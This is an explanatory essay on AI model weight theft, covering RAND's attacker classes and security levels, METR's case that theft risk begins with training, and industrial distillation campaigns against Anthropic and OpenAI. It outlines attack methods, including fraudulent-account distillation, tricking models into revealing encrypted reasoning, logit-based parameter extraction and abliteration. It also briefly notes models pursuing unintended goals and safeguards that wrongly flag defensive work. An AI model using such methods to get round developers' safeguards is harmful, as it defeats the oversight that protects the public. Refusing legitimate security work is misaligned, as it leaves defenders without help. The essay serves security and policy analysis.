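# Why the risk of AI model theft begins with training, not with public release

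## How model weights come into being and where the copies are kept

AI model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Training the largest models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of computer files. Anyone who copies these files and has suitable hardware and software can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Developers and policymakers have to decide whether to start protecting the files when a training run begins writing them, when tests find dangerous abilities in the model, or when the public gets access to it.

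### What weights are, and why a copy is enough

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers the network learns during training are called weights, and they start out more or less random. The training software feeds the network a passage and compares its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights hold what the model has learned. The architecture is the fixed plan by which the network combines the weights, including the number of layers and the width of each.

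A glossary by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a London defence think tank, treats architecture and weights together as the model, and a system as what results when someone builds that model into something larger. Most of the safeguards around a chatbot, such as account checks, usage logs and filters on questions and answers, belong to the system, so copying the weights does not copy them.

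The standard account of why model weights are worth stealing comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, which compares what it takes to make a set of weights with what it takes to use one. Making them requires training data, algorithmic refinements and computing power, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use them, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which many employees know and the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the price of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This estimate is for models of that time and leaves out the specialist staff and multi-chip servers that a terabyte-size model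 needs, but the gap between it and the cost of training is still very large.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training does change the weights themselves. It offers little protection after a theft, because whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) rated this loss of safeguards much worse than the loss of intellectual property.

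Weights are in one respect easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can keep weights on a small number of secured servers, whereas training techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Stealing those techniques is a separate problem from stealing weights.

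### From the first training run to deletion

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, a public service, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that in each of them the weights exist as files in well-defined locations. Only the last two involve outside customers. Developers seldom publish how many copies they hold, so outsiders have to estimate the number from how each stage works.

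The first large training run lasts weeks or months and uses thousands of chips. The weights are held in the chips' memory, split and duplicated across the machines. Because hardware fails often at this scale, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. A single run therefore leaves a series of files, each containing the model at a different stage of training. The engineers who operate the run can access these files, as can the administrators of the cluster and its storage. If the developer rents its machines, some of the cloud provider's staff may also have access. Software such as the training code, the job scheduler and the backup system can access the files too.

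Post-training starts from one of the later checkpoints and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Research teams experiment with many variants, compare them and abandon most. Each variant is either a full new set of weights or a smaller file that modifies an existing set. One may be a helpful-only model, which assists with any request and is used by the developer in testing. Dozens of versions could easily exist by the end, and more people handle them than handled the first training run. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres.

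Frontier safety policies, in which leading developers set out how they will keep the risks of their models acceptable, typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Testing needs only a few running copies, but it can bring in people from outside the company. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access for them. A black-box tester sends questions and reads answers. White-box testing is the kind that brings outsiders close to the weight files, because the tester can examine the model's internals, which may include the weights themselves.

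In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model for their work, often before any customer does. The developer loads copies onto inference servers, which run finished models rather than train them. A few dozen copies may be enough. Most employees can now query the model, but RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to them, so the developer can place a restrictive interface between employees and the weight file. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authority to access the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart argues that security teams should also treat the AI models running in a data centre as a new type of insider threat.

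Developers usually release a model as a service. Customers send text over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send text back without sending the weights. Serving millions of people still requires many copies of the model, plausibly hundreds or more, running in several data centres, some of which may belong to cloud companies. The service also has to be online at all times, and RAND notes that this limits how far a developer can isolate the model. An on-premises arrangement also places a copy on another organisation's machines.

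When a newer model replaces an old one, the developer shuts down the old model's serving copies and reuses the hardware. A handful of files probably remain: an archived version, its backups, and any checkpoints and variants nobody has deleted. Good security practice adds to these copies, since RAND's list of security controls recommends regular backups of weights. The list also includes a central inventory of production models, but this could omit an abandoned variant that never went into production. The 2024 study counted backups, researchers' local copies and leftover training checkpoints among the less secure copies that let a thief avoid the main defences.

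Deleting a model ends the risk of theft only if every copy is deleted. A developer that erases the released version but keeps a late checkpoint still has most of the model. Ordinary data has often survived when it was supposed to have been destroyed, and RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

### Theft, leaks, imitation and publication

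Weights, or the abilities they carry, can leave a developer in several ways, and what a safeguard can do depends on which one is involved. Weight theft is unauthorised copying by an outsider who breaks in or an employee who misuses legitimate access. In an accidental leak, the developer, or someone it trusted with a copy, exposes the files by mistake. Even very large files can leak this way. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a single access credential with overly broad permissions, while RAND assumed that the largest models of the time needed only some terabytes.

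The word "leak" also covers cases in which somebody passes the files on deliberately. Whatever the motive, nobody can recall the copies once they circulate. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

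Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies some of the original model's abilities without copying its files. It requires access to the model's answers, which a public service provides. RAND included distillation in its catalogue of attacks, which makes the catalogue somewhat broader than weight theft in the strict sense. The catalogue also includes extraction, the attempt to reconstruct the weights themselves from a model's answers. The views of RAND's experts on extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

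Some developers choose to publish their weights for anyone to download. After that, according to RAND, there is no value in securing particular copies. Publication is the only one of these events that a developer can weigh in advance, using test results.

A release gate is a decision rule that a model must satisfy before outsiders get access, whether the developer has written the rule into its own policy or a government imposes it. Staff or outside testers measure what the model can do, someone compares the results with a limit, and the model is released, released with restrictions, or withheld. The gate determines who may use the model, in what form (a chat service, an on-premises copy, or a download), and with which safeguards. Refusing release keeps customers from using the model but doesn't delete its checkpoints and variants, which are already on disk by the time anyone applies the rule.

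Release gates are only one possible element of a frontier safety policy. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, says they cover the risks of both developing and deploying models.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight security dates from the RAND study of May 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security personnel, specialists from the security industry and senior staff of frontier AI companies. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes by which someone might get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

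- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion

Most of the vectors are known to have been used against real organisations, though not necessarily AI companies. Where public evidence was missing, the researchers relied on several experts' judgement.

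The study defined five classes of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Experts then rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class. In announcing the study, RAND (2024) gave one example from the AI-specific category, in which an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of success and the most sophisticated state more than 80 per cent. The ratings assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained, so these figures are not probabilities of losing the weights.

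Each security level describes a system that can withstand the corresponding class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Approximate scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
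| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far smaller means but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

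The levels are cumulative. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that it would require help from the national security community. Experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND stressed that the measures listed for each level are guidelines, not a compliance regime.

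A security level also means little unless every copy of the model meets it. RAND warns that even when security is otherwise comprehensive, a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy. It therefore treats gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls, and places that step as early as SL2.

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) claims that the 2024 study set a standard which many frontier laboratories now use, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the term in its title from that study. Companies do not publish where they stand on the scale, so their security levels are hard to establish. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few of the most advanced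 might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some remained well below the rest.

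## The case that theft risk begins with training

A security level describes how well a developer guards its weights, but not when the guarding has to start. METR argued in January 2025 that it has to start with training, because that is when there is first something to steal. Other researchers had made most of the same points in 2023. It is easy to read more into the argument than it supports.

### The argument in four steps

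1. To steal a model, a thief needs only a copy of the weights that exists and that the thief can reach.
2. Training creates such a copy, and the developer normally keeps at least one from then on.
3. A release gate operates later and controls something else, namely whether outsiders may use the model.
4. A release gate alone therefore cannot keep the risk of theft below any given limit.

If a developer approves a model at its gate, it sets up serving copies, which give a thief more places to look. If it refuses, the checkpoints and variants stay where they were, behind the same defences. Neither decision affects a copy that someone has already stolen.

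The case rests mostly on the fact that a person with access to a training run's checkpoints can copy them, whether or not the model has any customers. It is also fairly certain that checkpoints exist before a release review, since there must be a model to review.

Whether a thief can reach a copy depends on the developer's defences and on who is trying to get past them, and companies publish little about either. A thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, and neither depends on release. RAND (2024) considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

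A developer could try to fix its release gate by adding a security requirement, so that no model goes to customers until the company's defences reach a certain standard. This would protect the serving copies from their first day. But it would not protect the model during the weeks or months it had already sat behind weaker defences, and a developer that never sought to release the model would never have to meet the requirement. A company that knows the requirement is coming has a reason to build its defences early, so the gate might indirectly lower the risk before release, but it would not set a limit on that risk.

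### METR's objection to relying on tests before release

METR makes this case briefly in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which criticizes what was then common practice. Company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focused on checks before public release to ensure that the model was safe and the company's security was sufficient. Much of the work of outside evaluators had the same focus, and METR criticized its own past work along with that of Apollo Research and the British government's institute, UK AISI.

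METR objected to this practice because merely possessing a powerful AI model, or using it inside the company, can endanger people who have never dealt with the developer. It compared the practice with the testing of consumer products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through clinical trials before selling them, because the main danger is to the consumer. The same approach would suit AI if most of the harm came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

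Theft is one such danger. The others are misuse by employees and AI systems that pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR wrote that tests before release do "nothing" to stop employees who misuse a model before the tests are run, or to catch a system that misbehaves during training, but that they do "little" about harm from theft. METR did not explain the milder wording, but it seems right. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may prompt the developer to guard the model's files better, although it cannot recover a copy that has already been stolen.

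METR suggested that a better comparison is research on dangerous pathogens and the development of nuclear technology. In both fields, holding the material is itself dangerous, and society requires strong security long before anyone deploys the result. METR wanted the same requirement for developers of AI models that could potentially automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons, but not for every training run.

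In a footnote to the post, METR called training "much less reversible" than internal use or public deployment. A developer can end the risks of internal use by no longer using the model, and can prevent outsiders from misusing it through a public service by withdrawing it from that service. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights it has produced are still on disk. METR held that possession of the weights creates a risk "even if no further training occurs".

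Withdrawing a model prevents further harm from its use, though it does not undo harm that users have already done. The weights can still be stolen for as long as the files exist. METR describes possession as risky "absent strong security", so a developer with good enough defences can keep its weights without imposing an unacceptable risk on anyone. Deleting every copy would also end the risk of theft, though that is harder than it sounds. The difference still affects how a company should plan. It can wait for test results before deciding on release, and can reverse that decision later, but protection for a checkpoint has to be ready when the software writes the file.

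METR therefore recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. It also recommends that they test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the very least before widespread internal use, and prioritize securing their models' weights before they develop more powerful models.

Only the last of these measures protects the files directly. Early testing reduces the risk of theft only if the results change how the developer guards the weights or whether it continues training. Developers can forecast a model's capabilities before the first checkpoint, but these forecasts are rough. METR cited research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to build or run it, as a basis for them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American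 standards agency, lists the difficulty of prediction among the main challenges in managing misuse. The amount of training data, computing power and model size are useful guides in some cases, but their relationship to particular capabilities is uncertain.

A developer that waits for a confident forecast may therefore leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. RAND mentioned that developers could avoid this by applying strong security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. Some harmless models would then get expensive protection.

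METR also called for companies to be more open, by publishing policies on how they will decide to scale up, disclose dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks of development and internal use, and by protecting whistleblowers better. More openness could increase the risk of theft, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. METR conceded in another footnote that secrecy about a model's existence or capabilities gives some protection, and said that companies need not share everything about their models.

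### Earlier statements of the idea

Parts of this argument appeared well before METR's post. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers test models both for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to apply them harmfully, and use the results in decisions about training, deployment, transparency and security, with security treated separately from deployment. It recommends intensive attack exercises against a company's entire development and deployment infrastructure, and a rule that two people must authorise any change to that infrastructure. It also recommends testing weaker models before a large training run, because they might give early warning, and continuing to test at regular intervals during the run. Worrying results could justify a pause. These proposals make most sense if a model can be dangerous before release, but the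 main text does not say that someone could steal it before then.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two months later with several of the same contributors, stated explicitly that "theft is feasible before deployment". A government could require developers to get a licence before deploying a frontier model widely, by showing that it meets safety standards, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that such a licence might be inadequate alone for models capable of large-scale harm, and the first reason they gave was that models can leak or be stolen before deployment.

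Developers often use a model internally and have crowdworkers test it before wide release, so the line between development and deployment is blurred. Some developers may never intend to release a model broadly, and may instead use it to create intellectual property that they distribute by other means. A licence for development could cover these cases. It might require adequate protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

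They looked to experimental aircraft and pathogens for precedents. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate and flies under special restrictions, even while its makers are still doing research. The Federal Select Agent Program is closer to the comparison that METR later made. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous biological agents and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections. Possession alone triggers these duties, so they apply even to a laboratory that will never supply anything to the public.

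The parallel is weaker on one point, because officials can list a known pathogen before a laboratory acquires it, whereas a developer may discover what a model can do only some time after training it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that people may not know how important it was to contain a model until somebody has already published, reproduced or stolen it. A licensing rule that starts with training would therefore have to cover models based on what they might be able to do, which makes the burden of the rule a serious consideration. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing appropriate only for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be excessive for developers of 2023 models. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

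Developers had accepted at least part of the point by then. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it was continuing to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". RAND's 2024 list of environments to protect had begun with training. The NIST draft, from the same month as METR's post, makes protection from unauthorised access a separate objective from measuring and mitigating the risks of deployment, with the qualification "if necessary".

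The distinction between guarding a model and deciding whether to release it was already fairly familiar when METR wrote about it. METR added a comparison of what developers can and cannot reverse, and directly criticized a testing regime it had helped build.

### Why the conclusion is a modest one

The four steps show that release gates are insufficient, but they give companies no reason to abandon those gates. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a company's service for cyberattacks or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and called such testing "likely a necessary measure". It wanted the other measures to get more attention because companies had neglected them.

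A release gate also has some effect on theft itself, because it limits how far the model's exposure grows. A developer that withholds a model avoids creating hundreds of serving copies and placing copies on customers' machines. If it decides not to publish the weights, there is still a reason to guard them.

The argument also does not show that most of the risk comes early. It would hold even if the chance of theft before release were one in ten thousand. Shevlane and colleagues described deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the external world. They were discussing many kinds of harm, but the point plausibly applies to theft too, since a released model runs in more places, has to stay online and is known to everyone who might want it. Comparing the risk before and after release requires estimates of how long each period lasts and how exposed the copies are during it, and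 these cannot be derived from the premises about files.

The 2023 leak of Meta's language model, LLaMA, also suggests that the risk comes after training. Meta had given the weights to researchers who applied for them, and according to Anderljung and colleagues, users posted them on several websites within a week, in violation of the terms. Meta had already allowed copies to leave the company, so this was a failure of controlled distribution. The leak is weak evidence about how often thieves succeed earlier, because a company may never discover that a competent spy has stolen a checkpoint, and has little reason to announce the theft if it does.

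The same reasoning counts against relying on any other one-off decision. A review before training can prevent theft completely if it leads the developer not to train the model. But if training goes ahead, the model's files may exist for years, and only continuous protection limits the risk of theft during that time. This is a reason to set separate conditions for storing a model and for deploying it, as some company policies already do.

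### Theft of training methods before any weights exist

The risk of one kind of theft begins even before training. METR's post mentions in passing that thieves may want a developer's algorithmic secrets, which they could use to build their own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect these secrets, which they call algorithmic insights and define as novel techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. They include new architectures, training algorithms, discoveries about how performance changes with scale, and ways of selecting and cleaning data. A developer needs much of this before it can start a training run, so a thief can steal it before the first checkpoint exists.

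Such methods are very valuable. Every eight months between 2012 and 2023, improvements in algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A stolen method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards, although, unlike stolen weights, it gives the thief no model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Anyone who had obtained this technique before its publication could have made each generation of language models they trained much more usable.

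To profit from such a method, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, shows that good algorithms can reduce the need for hardware but not remove it. It reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of a model that competed with leading American ones. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A criminal group without such resources could do much more with stolen weights than with a stolen training method.

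Methods are also harder to contain. Some of the most valuable are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts consulted gave the highest priority to human routes such as careless talk, conference presentations and social contact with outsiders. They rated several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people hold all of it, but this hampers research because people need to combine ideas from different teams.

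Protecting every checkpoint from the first day of a run would still leave these routes open. But neglecting the checkpoints would also put some methods at risk, because access to the weights can reveal techniques used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protection for methods as an addition, made after a developer has secured its models to an appropriate level. The two levels can differ. A company that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights might reasonably aim for level 4 on the weights and level 2 on the methods.

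## The case for release as the main control point

One can accept every step of METR's argument and still think release is the right place to concentrate controls. The argument shows that controls at release leave some risk unaddressed, but it doesn't show how much. If that risk is small, a developer with limited money and staff should devote most of them to the decision to give outsiders access, and give its checkpoints ordinary good security. Release changes a great deal, both for people who want to misuse a model and for people who want to steal it.

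### Harms that need customers

Before release, only the developer's staff, its testers and anyone who has stolen a copy can put a model to harmful use. After release, anyone with an account can try. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) listed cyberattacks, scams and the generation of child sexual abuse material among the common types of misuse. She said the leading American companies monitor for misuse in several layers but have had "mixed success" because they also want their products to be easy to use.

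A review before release suits these harms well. The model is nearly finished by then, so testers can measure roughly what customers will get. The developer can use the results to choose filters, identity checks or a smaller group of customers, and can continue to monitor use after release. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

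Stolen weights would allow the same misuse with fewer safeguards, but models are hard to steal. Most people who would use one for fraud could not break into a data centre, or run a terabyte-size model if they did. Checks before release, and the safeguards they require, provide nearly all the protection against these people. State intelligence agencies and insiders can attempt theft, so the case for focusing on customers is strong for most harmful uses but weaker for the few that might be worst. METR accepts most of this case, having called testing before release probably necessary.

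### More places to steal from

Release also makes theft easier, because the serving copies bring more administrators, contractors and suppliers into contact with the weights. The risk does not grow in proportion to the number of copies, because a thief who defeats an access system shared by two hundred identical servers needs only one copy. Running the model in another company's cloud adds more risk, because that company's staff and mistakes can also expose the weights.

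A developer and its partners can protect models differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI was still working in September 2026 to give partner-hosted models the same defences against one kind of extraction that its own products had. Those defences concern the model's output, so this is only indirect evidence of how well partners guard the weight files.

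Some customers want the weights on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign" clouds, which keep data and systems within a country's legal borders. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest to address this. The weights travel encrypted. Before they can run, the customer's processors produce a signed report of the hardware and software in use, and a key broker releases the decryption key only if the report meets all the developer's conditions.

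The scheme is a developer preview, and its public test suite checks the protocol's logic on synthetic evidence, not the security of real hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges that if an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind. For now, a developer that places weights with a customer still has to rely partly on trust in that customer.

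### Protection by obscurity

Secrecy also protects an unannounced model, as METR conceded. The developer gives up that protection at release by publishing the model's name and test scores and letting everyone try it.

Competitors respond quickly to this information. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers on a large scale when Anthropic launched a new model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. MiniMax was querying the model, not trying to steal its weights, but a thief choosing a target could learn from the same announcement.

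Secrecy offers much less protection against the attackers who worry security specialists most. An employee already knows the model exists. A foreign intelligence service can assume that every leading developer is training a successor to its current product, and may want whatever is on the cluster without knowing its name or scores. Secrecy also has a drawback for the public. METR objected that a company developing a model in secret exposes people to risk without their knowledge or consent. It proposed that companies disclose responsibly but not necessarily at once, as researchers do with newly found software flaws.

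### Distillation

Competitors can collect a model's answers on an industrial scale only after release. Staff and testers can save answers too, but the developer knows who they are and can limit how many questions they ask. Controlling release can therefore prevent distillation (training another model on those answers), which securing the weight files cannot do.

A company that wants to distil Claude needs accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so Chinese laboratories use resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own service and on third-party clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The laboratory then sends many variations of a prompt aimed at one skill and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks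 or grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic said that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and also asked it to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In June, it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to senators and White House officials, alleging a campaign that ran from April to June through almost 25,000 accounts. Eastland's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, describes the letter.

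| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering and multi-step autonomous work |

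These claims come from Anthropic, a competitor that used the February report to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic is well placed to count requests on its own service, and it said it traced them through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It is less able to judge how much the answers improved the models trained on them.

OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a memo reported by Bloomberg (Taipei Times, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI published a fuller account of a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software only as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. One method was to copy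 a block from one conversation into another and ask the model there to reveal its contents. The requests began on 1 July, and about 16,000 followed an extraction pattern during a surge on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group of the campaign's operators to Moonshot.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who got what they could by manipulating a service open to them. According to the report, they "did not break our encryption, compromise a database", or reach stored conversations directly. This supports the case for release as the main control point, because a company with perfectly guarded weights could have suffered the same campaign.

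A few weeks earlier, three American agencies had officially backed the companies' accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so its answers could at most have gone into later versions. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

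#### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, a public dispute broke out over how much of a distilled model's ability comes from its teacher. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, which it said could compete with leading American systems. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some specialists doubted Fable could have been the main source because the two models had launched so close together. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that others complained that nobody had produced evidence and pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 itself.

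Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models. The campaign OpenAI later described does little to settle the matter, because it surged after Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3. The three agencies repeated the claim about Fable in September. Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to tougher measures against China, acknowledged in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that no outsider knew how much of the model's advanced abilities came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

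Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model at once. Distillation is therefore an important reason to think carefully about release, but its prevalence is a poor measure of how often anyone steals weights.

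#### What developers can do after release

A release control can stop distillation completely only by keeping the model from customers. Once the model is on sale, the developer has to defend against distillation every day. Anthropic's February figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account. A busy legitimate customer might make as many, so the company has to look for patterns across many accounts.

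Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where defences were looser. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but if it is true, Anthropic's success partly moved the problem to OpenAI.

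In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request had an average success rate of 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reported that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. OpenAI also found that models trained on another model's full reasoning generally acquired more cyber ability than models trained only on what users normally see, which is why it treats hidden reasoning as a safety matter as well as a commercial one. All these results are internal and concern the reasoning, and a competitor can still train on the visible answers.

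### Inferring parameters through the public interface

Attackers can also learn something about the weights themselves by querying a model. In 2024 researchers showed that they could recover part of a commercial language model's parameters through its public interface. They exploited the model's last layer, which turns an internal list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. Because all the scores are computed from that shorter list, they can't vary independently. With scores from enough queries, an attacker can work out the list's length and reconstruct the final layer, up to a change of coordinates.

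The finding mattered because it demonstrated an attack on products in use, which had until then been a theoretical worry. But the recovered layer is a small part of a large model, and the method gives no access to the layers beneath it, so nobody could run the model with the result. Providers responded by restricting the interface features that revealed the scores the attack needed.

The prominent extraction attacks of 2026 target models' reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, describes tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged the report. Reasoning is valuable training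 material, but it contains none of the model's weights.

Both kinds of attack need an interface the attacker can query, so they become a serious concern at release. They add much less to the case than distillation does, because the parameter attack obtained very little of the model and the providers could change the interface once they knew about either problem.

### When the developer publishes the weights

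The case for treating release as the main control point is strongest when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download. The developer still has reason to guard its unpublished variants and its next model.

A developer that publishes a model also gives up the control it would keep with a hosted service. Users can alter the model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they do. One method, abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. For a dangerous model, the decision to publish may therefore be the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

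People disagree about whether publishing model weights does more harm than good. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. In one recent example, Hugging Face turned to open models while investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

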